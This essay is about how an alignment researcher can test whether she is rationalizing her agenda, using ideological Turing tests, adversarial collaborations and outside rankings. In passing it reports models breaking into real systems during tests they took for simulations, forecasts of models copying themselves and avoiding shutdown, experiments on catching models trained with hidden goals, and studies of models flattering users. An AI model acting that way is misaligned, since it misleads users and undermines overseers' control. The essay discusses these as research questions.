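There seems to be no published test in which supporters of an alignment agenda, or people with a given view of AI risk, judged imitations of their case without knowing who wrote them. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Ideological Turing Tests*, includes the results of the vegetarian test from 2015, reports of games at meetups, and an attempt in November 2025 to state the case for effective altruism.

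The closest match on the list is an account of the strategy of Conjecture, an AI safety company. An intern there wrote the first version in 2023 as an attempt to pass an ideological Turing test, and published it in February 2024 after the company responded positively. But the readers at Conjecture knew who had written it and had no genuine texts to compare it with, and the writer was working for the company, not for a rival. The account does show that someone can write up another group's view of the problem to that group's satisfaction. Ruth could try the same thing in an afternoon by sending Lena a page and asking what is wrong with it. This won't give her a pass rate, but Lena will probably find the worst mistakes.

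### Passing the test or improving the argument

*Steelmanning* means building the strongest version of a view, even if its supporters don't hold that version. Rob Bensinger, who has long taken part in debates about AI risk, argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) that people should organise most disagreements around understanding each other well enough to pass as supporters of each other's views, and keep steelmanning for special occasions. What someone believes is a factual question, and a person who replaces the belief with a better one has stopped trying to answer it. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who finds that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble what he thinks. Bensinger cares about whether people can pass on the substance of a view, not on its jargon.

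Zack M. Davis, in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), replies that people usually want to know about the world, and other people's beliefs are only a means to that. Davis couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't think learning to do so is worth the time. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test before they criticise, because that would make it harder to point out flaws. When a criticism is faulty but close to a good one, someone who cares about the truth will repair it and answer the repaired version, as programmers routinely do with each other's code.

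Commenters on both posts noticed that a person can manage one of the two practices without the other. One person replying to Bensinger was in a discussion where they could pass as the other side but couldn't build a version of the view that made sense to them. Another, replying to Davis, asked how anyone could strengthen a view they didn't yet understand.

Suppose Ruth believes that agent foundations assumes future AI systems will be perfectly rational. She finds this implausible, so to be charitable she argues against the weaker claim that they will be roughly rational. She'll feel that she has been more than fair, but Lena, who works on agent foundations, may never have assumed either. If Ruth had first tried to pass as a supporter, Lena's colleagues would have corrected her.

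But Ruth wants to know which agenda matters more, and Lena's colleagues may not have found the best argument for their own work. If their argument is bad, reproducing it perfectly gives Ruth good reason to reject it but little reason to reject the agenda. Davis is right on this point, so Ruth should steelman agent foundations once she has shown that she understands it.

The test has one clear advantage over steelmanning for detecting a rationalization, which is that other people decide whether Ruth passes, while she judges the strength of her steelman herself. Davis calls the test niche but would still ask someone to take it if there were reason to suspect they cared about something other than the truth, "like winning acclaim for 'their own' current theories". That suspicion applies to a researcher who may be rationalizing their own agenda.

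### Understanding a case and still weighing it unfairly

Caplan thought that a pass is also evidence about who is right. A view is less likely to be true if people who can explain it correctly still reject it, and more likely to be true if nearly everyone who comes to understand it agrees. He called this an imperfect criterion, and it is more useful to an onlooker than to Ruth. An onlooker who learns that she passed has some reason to take her rejection of agent foundations more seriously. Ruth already knew that she rejected it, so she has learned only that she wasn't rejecting a caricature.

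A researcher can also pass by remembering views they used to hold. One reader of Caplan's Econlib post, who had been a socialist before becoming a libertarian, expected to state the socialist case easily. An interpretability researcher who spent two years on agent foundations before switching could pass just as easily, but may since have come up with convenient reasons for the switch.

An essay can state a rival agenda's case perfectly without showing how likely the writer thinks each premise is. Suppose the case for agent foundations depends on two premises: that methods tested on today's models will fail on far more capable ones, and that, if so, theorists can produce something usable in time. Lena gives the first premise a 70% chance and the second 50%, so she thinks the case has a 35% chance of being right. Ruth gives them 40% and 10%, which makes 4%. Both could write the same essay and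 convince every judge that they support the agenda, even though Lena thinks the case is almost nine times as likely to be right as Ruth does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI risk, forecasters summarized each other's arguments well but hardly changed their forecasts.

So a pass should only slightly change Ruth's estimate that she is rationalizing. If 80% of researchers with sound importance claims would pass and 60% of those who are rationalizing would too, a pass lowers the probability of rationalization from 50% to 43%, and a fail raises it to 67%. These rates are invented, but the pass rate among rationalizers can't be very low, because a clever person can rationalize and still learn what the other side thinks. Ruth may also fail for reasons other than rationalization, such as writing badly under time pressure or never having had a reason to study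 theory. If she fails, she should read what the judges marked, talk to two or three of them, and try again with new prompts. If she still ranks the agendas the same way once she understands the rival case, her ranking didn't depend on the misunderstanding.

She can separately test how she weighs the two agendas by writing a probability next to each premise in her essay, then doing the same for the case for interpretability. If she gives theorists a 10% chance of producing something usable in time and interpretability researchers a 60% chance, she owes Lena an explanation of the difference. "We already have working tools" might be a good one, if she can say why those tools should still work on the systems she is worried about.

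## Working with a rival to test the disagreement

Ruth gives theorists a 10% chance of producing something usable in time, and Lena gives them 50%. Each can state the other's case, so more explaining probably won't bring their estimates closer, but an experiment might. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design and run a test of their disagreement together. Ruth wrote her earlier crux alone and asked Lena only for odds. This time Lena also helps choose the experiment, which makes it much harder for Ruth to pick one that suits her.

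### The procedure

Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an influential early example in 2001. It concerned a puzzle in which people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether the mistake disappears when people estimate how many of 100 such women fit each description. Mellers acted as arbiter. The procedure they recommended goes roughly like this:

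1. The two sides agree on what they dispute, in terms specific enough for a result to count against one of them.
2. Each side writes down what it expects, which results would change its mind, and how it would interpret an unwelcome one. The arbiter keeps this record, because people misremember their predictions.
3. They design a study that both accept as a fair test, and the arbiter settles any deadlock.
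4. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other walks away.
5. Each side may propose one follow-up experiment, since people who dislike a result tend to find flaws in the study afterwards.
6. They publish together. If they still disagree about what the results mean, each side writes its own discussion, within a length they agreed beforehand.

Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end, and later collaborators have mostly had the same experience. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough.

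Most of the scholars found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because they argued for so long about methods. Serious conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of those only in the right circumstances. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and no one who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

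The scholars advised others to sign an agreement at the start to publish the results whichever side won. They also wanted an arbiter whom both sides trusted. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she couldn't favour either side.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute study that gave Ruth the measures for scoring her cruxes comes closest to a dispute within alignment research. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested many of them.

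The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, where the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran most of these calls.

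| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of forecasts at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

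The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the most promising. The strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 had no better crux than this one.

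Learning whether METR had found these abilities would do little to narrow the disagreement between the middle pair, who were given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Blake would hardly move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, so they would be further apart. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so they could expect their gap of 22.7 percentage points to shrink by about one point, or 5.35% on the study's measure of disagreement. That convergence would come mainly from Yael becoming less worried after METR didn't find the abilities.

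Each camp's most informative question for the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

The study did more to locate the disagreement than to reduce it. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The median member of each camp gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while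 the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

### Questions that events have overtaken

Most of the study's questions run until 2030, but events have already made one of them harder to judge. The question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system costing at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, and the list of qualifying behaviour includes autonomous hacking. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described how its models broke into real systems during tests that the models had been told were simulations. People could argue about whether this was power-seeking, and the incidents would count only if developers also tried to disable or destroy the system.

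In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but the institute leaves open how much a good record on such questions should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

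### Three experiments in other fields

The AI risk study tested opinions about the future, but rivals in other fields have been able to collect data. In 2025, *Nature* published the Cogitate Consortium's test of two theories of consciousness on 256 people. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system integrates information, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the frontal areas play a large part in this.

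Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions, which the team registered publicly in advance. Some of each theory's predictions failed. Areas at the back of the brain didn't stay synchronised, though the first theory predicted they would. When an image disappeared, the frontal areas mostly lacked the burst of activity that the second theory predicted. Leading supporters still kept their theories. The wider argument grew more bitter, and in 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The collaborators had agreed on what each theory predicted, but not on how many failed predictions would be enough to reject it.

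In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) examined an old dispute about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, or extremists more rigidly than moderates. The adversaries listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and removed any that one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence. They then chose matched pairs of political statements, one congenial to liberals and the other to conservatives. A moderator who had taken no side in the dispute analysed the answers of 6,181 people.

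The effects were tiny. On a scale from −100 to 100, people one standard deviation more conservative changed their beliefs by about one point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme by between 1 and 1.5 points less. The adversaries agreed on those numbers, but they had deliberately not decided beforehand how large an effect had to be to matter, and they accepted that supporters of two rival hypotheses could each claim the result as support. Bowes and colleagues stopped short of a concession, writing that researchers, themselves included, might need to update their beliefs.

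Opinions shifted more in a narrower dispute. People who look at a crowd of faces tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority group. Two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when that group is also a minority in their own community. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to extract each camp's claims, identify the central disagreements and draft experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments. People did overestimate more when the group was also a minority in their community, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

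Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this collaboration with one that used no AI, so the language models may not be the reason it worked. It probably helped that the question was narrow. The experimenters could vary exactly what was in dispute, which nobody can do with the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### What Ruth can learn before there are any results

A researcher who doubts their own motives can learn a lot just from designing the test. Suppose Ruth's rival is Omar, who works on scalable oversight. Both want to catch models that deceive their users. Ruth thinks this requires looking inside a model, while Omar thinks people can do it by questioning the model with help from other AI systems.

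Before they meet, Ruth writes down the experiment she would run on her own and gives it to an arbiter. Omar then reads it and notices that she plans to use models from the same family her team used to develop its tools. She would also count only the deceptive models each team finds, so a team that labeled every model deceptive would get a perfect score. And she has given his team no AI assistants, though nobody working on his agenda would attempt the job without them.

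Ruth might have made each of these choices innocently. But suppose eight of them could reasonably have gone either way, and at least seven favoured interpretability. If she had flipped a coin for each, that would happen only 3.5% of the time. She may have favoured interpretability because she knows what her own tools need and has never had to think about what his need. Whatever the cause, she has found a bias in her judgment that she would have missed through introspection, and it may also affect how she reads other people's experiments.

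Participants in real collaborations describe similar discoveries. One participant told Isch and colleagues that an analytical decision by the participant's own team had partly caused a drastic contradiction with the existing model. Another valued having to justify choices that a different team might consider arbitrary. Arbiters could see how each side would have designed the study alone, and thought those designs would have led to confident and contradictory conclusions.

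Omar will also object to vague predictions that a friendly colleague might accept. If Ruth says that access to internals "should help a lot", he can ask how many more models her team would classify correctly, and whether she would still expect that improvement if the models were twice as large.

The check gives a false pass if Ruth picks a mild opponent, or a dispute whose outcome wouldn't affect her agenda. Researchers who suspect their ideas would fail a test can also decline to take part, so an unexplained refusal should worry her more than an unwelcome result. But a failed negotiation doesn't prove that she is rationalizing, since she and Omar may be unable to work together, or may discover that their agendas don't lead to competing predictions.

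### An experiment two agendas can share

Ruth and Omar's agendas do make competing predictions. Lena could arbitrate because she supports neither agenda, though she might want both to fail. They adapt the auditing experiment from Ruth's earlier crux. The outside laboratory now trains 40 models and gives only 20 of them a hidden goal, and each team has to decide which ones have it. Omar's team still can't look inside the models, but it can question them with AI assistants. Both teams have to stop changing their tools before the laboratory chooses the goals.

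Ruth predicts that her team will classify 80% of the models correctly and Omar's 60%. Omar predicts 70% for both. They agree to treat a lead of six or more models for Ruth's team as a result in her favour. If the teams' mistakes are independent, such a lead will occur about 73% of the time if Ruth's prediction is right and about 9% of the time if Omar's is. Ruth starts out 80% sure that hers is the right one of the two, and Omar is 80% sure of his. They can then calculate what each should believe afterwards:

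| Probability that Ruth's prediction is right | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 80% | 20% |
| After a lead of six or more | 97% | 67% |
| After a smaller lead, or none | 54% | 7% |

They sign these numbers and give them to Lena. They also list the problems that would invalidate the experiment, as Ruth did for her crux. Each then reserves the right to run one follow-up test. Omar might repeat the test on more capable models without letting either team adapt its tools, because he suspects that Ruth's success depends on the models being simple.

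The result will show which method is better at catching these models, but not which agenda matters more, since interpretability might be worth pursuing for other reasons and both methods might fail on later systems. Still, if Ruth thinks interpretability matters mainly because it can catch deception, a poor result should make her less confident that it matters.

### When the agendas aim at different problems

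Ruth and Lena would have much more trouble, because the theory that agent foundations researchers are looking for doesn't imply how many of 40 models an auditor will classify correctly. Lena could guess, but a wrong guess wouldn't undermine anything her agenda depends on.

Consciousness researchers have met the same difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* presents one test from INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration among supporters of theories that try to explain different things. The paper notes that an experiment in such a collaboration may test one theory directly, while supporters of the others have to add assumptions to make any prediction, and then have little confidence in it. If everyone insists on an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction, they may test something peripheral to all of them.

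Ruth and Lena can look for a question that both their cases depend on. Lena's case for agent foundations assumes that methods tested on today's models will fail on far more capable ones, and Ruth's case for interpretability assumes that at least some of hers won't. They could each record how quickly they expect the performance of Ruth's current tools to fall, then apply those tools, unchanged, to each new generation of models for two years. This would test Lena's objection to interpretability, but not whether theorists can produce anything better. For that, they may have to settle for writing a page together on what progress in theory would look like and when they would expect to see it.

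### Bias or different starting points

People can argue carefully for eight weeks and hardly change their views even though they listened to each other. In Ruth and Omar's table, both interpret the experiment by the same rule, but they started so far apart that a small lead would still leave them 47 percentage points apart.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree once they know each other's conclusions, but only if they started from identical prior beliefs and all know that the others are rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors "problematic". The participants in the AI risk study began with different assumptions. Many sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that a long series of things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while many in the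 concerned group thought a long series of things would have to go right for it to survive.

The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. And the participants mostly exchanged arguments, which provide little new evidence about what AI will do decades from now.

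Bias could still explain part of the result. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study suggested in a comment that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to, not because they prefer such arguments. Another thought this was probably right but replied that the group might still be biased in judging those arguments, because the two camps had unequal stakes. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate to 2%. A third noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Participants who seemed to understand each other may therefore still have missed something important.

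Ruth can separate the two explanations better than an onlooker can, because she has signed her numbers. If her team gets only a small lead and she stays at 80%, her starting point can't explain why, since the 54% she signed already takes it into account. Either she has found a real flaw in the experiment, which Lena can check against the agreed list, or she is resisting the result.

She should spend more than a few minutes on those numbers before signing, though. Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned participants how they would react if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants had ten minutes to answer, their median forecast was that they would then put the risk of catastrophe at 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. If Ruth signs a number in a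 hurry and later departs from it, she may only be correcting a careless forecast.

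## Asking outsiders to rank research agendas

Ruth and Omar's experiment can show whose method catches more deceptive models, but both their careers depend on which agenda matters more. Ruth can also ask people who gain nothing from the answer to rank the agendas. This is one way of taking the *outside view*, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, or by what uninvolved people think, instead of by its details.

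Ruth can take a crude outside view without asking anyone. Suppose five agendas have equally many researchers, and each researcher believes their own agenda matters most. At most one of the five groups can be right, so at least 80% of these researchers are wrong. Ruth may have good evidence that her group is right, but people in the other four groups think they have such evidence too.

She should learn more from a ranking by outsiders, because they can look at the agendas directly. They may be mistaken about interpretability, but they have no personal reason to overrate it. Such outsiders are hard to find, because most people who know enough to rank alignment agendas work on one. Funders rank agendas whenever they award grants, but they are also judging the applicants.

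### Specialists grading their own fields

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked 105 areas of technical safety research. They invited 515 researchers to take part, mainly lead authors whose papers they had cited as examples of those areas. Only 53 did, about 10%.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about an area on a five-point scale. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a "promise" score out of 25.

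Research on forecasting which new abilities models gain as they grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance multiplied by 4.25 for tractability giving a score of 21.25. But only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three had answered 4 instead of 5, the score would have been 19.8 and the area would have come third. The sixth-placed area, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16 ratings of each kind.

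O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate only the areas they knew well, so specialists mostly rated their own fields. They did this because the list was too long for anyone to rate in full, and because they hoped to reduce bias by making the bias more uniform across areas. The second reason has some merit. Suppose every specialist overrates their own area by one point. If all 53 respondents rated every area, an area with ten specialists would gain 0.19 points on average, and an area with one specialist would gain 0.02. If specialists rated only their own areas, both areas would gain a full point and their order would stay the same.

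Ranking areas by their own specialists' ratings works only if every group inflates its ratings equally. If one group overrates its area by a point and another by half a point, the first area gains half a point on the second. That is a lot when the average importance of the top 15 areas ranged only from 4 to 5. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own areas, because the survey was anonymous.

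The design also explains why 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. People who thought their specialty was unimportant or hopeless would probably have left it, and a researcher who was rationalizing would give the same ratings as one with a sound belief. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless consider the result a strong signal for funders.

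### Leaving out self-ratings

Consider three specialists, X, Y and Z, who each rate all three of their areas:

| | X's area | Y's area | Z's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by X | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Rating by Y | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Rating by Z | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Self-rating only | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average without the self-rating | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

All three put their own area first. If a survey counts only self-ratings, X's and Y's areas tie for first and Z's comes last. If it leaves self-ratings out, Z's area comes first and X's last.

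Z's first place is fairly secure, because X rated Z's area above Y's, and Y rated it above X's. The half-point gap between Y's area and X's means much less, because Z, the only outsider who rated both, gave them equal scores. The gap comes from X giving Y's area a 3 and Y giving X's area a 2, which may show only that X is a more generous rater. Excluding self-ratings leaves each area with a different set of raters, so it's safer to compare each judge's rankings than to average the scores.

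O'Brien and colleagues could have collected outside ratings while keeping the survey anonymous. They had grouped the 105 areas into 20 categories, and respondents had already indicated which ones they knew. If each of the 53 respondents had also rated five randomly chosen categories outside their expertise, every category would have received about 13 outside ratings. The team could then have compared insiders' and outsiders' ratings of each category.

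### Who answers the other polls

In a poll of the whole field, larger agendas also have more voters. If 60 interpretability researchers and 10 agent foundations researchers all vote for their own work, interpretability wins 60 to 10 regardless of either agenda's merits.

AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 and recruited nearly all of them through LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports that respondents were most excited about interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and least excited about theory. Respondents also predicted this ranking accurately, so researchers know which agendas are popular. Berg and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean theorists should all move to interpretability, and they suspect that researchers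 prefer work with quick, measurable and prestigious results. AE Studio has a stake in this, because it expected its own approaches to count as theory.

Polls can also miss a whole camp. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts, who were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation most closely associated with agent foundations, but nobody from the institute was available for an interview.

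In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders asked attendees where the community should direct more resources. Of the 59 whose answers are public, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% named technical safety research. That answer doesn't show how important they thought technical research was, because the question was about where extra resources would help most.

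One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. The critic said the organisers had also recommended memos promoting work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any of them. Another commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each camp. Ruth can check her own choice of judges in the same way.

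Two groups can also give opposite answers to the same question. In 2026, CaML, an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran polls to help guide its research. According to *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, it put the same statements to 14 researchers and to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes over 15 polls. One statement was that extra work on s-risks, futures with suffering on a vast scale, is more important than extra work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to 5, the researchers averaged 1.2 and the readers −1.2. CaML cautions that its researchers were probably more interested in s-risks than most of the field.

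Ruth would care more about the statement that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The forum readers mostly agreed (84%), while the researchers were split almost evenly. The readers may have been more neutral about interpretability, or they may have known less about it.

### Knowledge against neutrality

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, measured this trade-off in medical research by linking almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health with the committees that judged them. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Permanent committee members had more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants with the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of close permanent ones. Each extra close permanent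 member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 3%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Close reviewers were also better at recognising good work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li measured quality by later citations. This was possible even for rejected applications because scientists often publish the research they proposed anyway. Excluding close reviewers from the committees would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Li concluded that the benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Citations aren't a neutral measure, though, since close reviewers may partly have been predicting what people in their own area would cite.

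Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 150 research proposals to each of 142 evaluators at an American medical school, without revealing who had written them. The evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point out of ten lower than those whose expertise was furthest from it. When the researchers ranked the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores instead of everyone's, the average proposal moved 32 places. Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals.

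Boudreau and colleagues think specialists score proposals close to their own work more harshly because they notice more of the flaws. Rivalry doesn't seem to explain the pattern. If evaluators had been protecting their own funding, they should have been especially hard on the very closest proposals, but scores fell steadily as proposals got closer. Senior and junior evaluators also behaved alike.

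The two results are compatible. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and could argue for them in committee, while Boudreau's evaluators judged anonymous proposals alone. A specialist can also be strict about individual projects and still believe the field matters most. Ruth's interpretability colleagues may harshly criticize her experimental design without questioning the value of interpretability, so their criticism isn't an outside view of the agenda.

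How much neutrality is worth depends on the number of judges. Suppose specialists overrate their agenda by one point but otherwise make small random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Outsiders have no bias but make larger random errors, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected squared error of their average rating is the squared bias plus the random variance divided by the number of judges:

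| | One judge | Five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Outsiders | 2.25 | 0.45 |

Ruth should trust one specialist over one outsider, but the average of five outsiders over the average of five specialists. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that the specialists share. Outsiders can share a bias too. If all five have seen the same impressive demonstration and never read a critique of it, their average will be little better than one opinion.

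### How one researcher can get a ranking

Ruth doesn't need 500 invitations. With help from Jonas, who hasn't chosen an agenda yet, she could do this in a few weeks:

1. Ruth picks five agendas and asks a supporter of each to describe it in 400 words, covering the problem, the method, the best evidence so far and what success would make possible.
2. She writes down where she expects each judge to place interpretability, and what she would conclude if they placed it much lower.
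3. Jonas recruits seven judges from several camps, including a prominent critic of interpretability. Anyone who works on one of the five agendas leaves it out of their ranking.
4. He removes the names of agendas, people and laboratories, shuffles the descriptions, and sends them out without mentioning Ruth.
5. The judges rank the agendas separately, with no ties. They give their main reason and say how confident they are.
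6. They discuss their disagreements in pairs and may then change their rankings.

The question needs careful wording. If Jonas asks which agenda deserves more money, judges will take into account how much each one already has. He could ask them to imagine that every agenda has 50 researchers of typical ability and to say which they would be most reluctant to close down.

The strict order keeps judges from politely giving every agenda a 4, as they could on a five-point scale. Groups that seek consensus can avoid comparisons altogether. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went through several rounds of comments from conference participants so that it would reflect their broad agreement. Ruth could use such a document to show that many researchers take her agenda seriously, but probably not that it matters more than a rival agenda.

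Removing the labels hides which agenda is Ruth's, so friends can't tailor their answers to please her, though an experienced judge can still recognise interpretability.

Even experienced researchers disagree widely about which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that a language model had written. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement was 49% across all preferences but 68% among those they then held with strong confidence. Jonas should therefore ask how confident people are in their preferences and give little weight to hesitant ones.

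Researchers' combined votes can be informative even when they agree with each other little more often than chance. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each independently pick it 62% of the time, they will agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). But a majority of seven such researchers would pick the better one 75% of the time. Researchers choosing between whole agendas may do better or worse, because agendas differ more than proposals do but the evidence about them is vaguer.

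### When the judges disagree with Ruth

Suppose Ruth expected interpretability to come first or second, and six of the seven judges put it in the bottom two. If the judges ranked at random, at least six would put it there only about 2% of the time. So the judges mostly share a low opinion of the agenda, and she has to explain why she rates it higher.

She may know something the judges don't. She can write down the evidence she thinks they missed, and Jonas can send it to them without her name and ask them to rank again. If they move interpretability up, the first result was a false alarm caused by an incomplete description. If they don't, she should look carefully at whatever still convinces her. It may be a sound reason if it is a result that she can explain but they weigh differently. But if it is a feeling that the work is going well, which the judges can't share because they aren't doing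 it, her skill would produce that feeling whether or not the agenda deserved a higher rank.

Ruth should be just as careful if the judges rank interpretability first. AE Studio's respondents already favoured it in 2024, so the judges may be repeating the field's general opinion. Their reasons will help her tell whether they are. An explanation of which danger interpretability would reduce, and why nothing else would, is some evidence for her claim that it's important, whereas a comment that everybody knows it's essential shows only that it's popular.

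Her written prediction is useful even if it is correct. If she expected outsiders to rank interpretability fourth and still believes it should be first, she already had a reason for discounting their opinion. She can check whether she wrote that reason down beforehand or thought of it when the rankings came in.

### Asking a language model instead

A language model can rank five agendas in seconds, while finding seven judges takes weeks, but the model may tell Ruth what she wants to hear. A Stanford team compared 11 models with people on questions about personal conflicts and harmful behaviour, and every model sided with the user more often than people did (Stanford University, 2026). Some questions came from online posts where most readers thought the poster was in the wrong.

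The problem is worst where there is no clear right answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models praised users more than their contribution and expected ability warranted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised users in 0.3% of its responses to chemistry questions and 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning questions. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its responses to moral reasoning questions. Newer models have since replaced both and may flatter less. But whether an agenda matters is much more like a moral question than a chemistry question, so Ruth should still be suspicious of compliments.

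She can reduce the flattery by changing how she asks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models scored 24 percentage points higher on its sycophancy scale when users made statements than when they asked questions. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", and both produced more than the same opinion attributed to someone else. UK AISI also found that having the model turn a statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic.

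Ruth's earlier conversations with the model can also affect its ranking. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes an experiment in which 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks. Models with access to those conversations tended to be more sycophantic than the same models without them, though not always. Ruth should therefore start a new session with memory turned off, paste in Jonas's unlabelled descriptions, and ask for a ranking without saying who she is.

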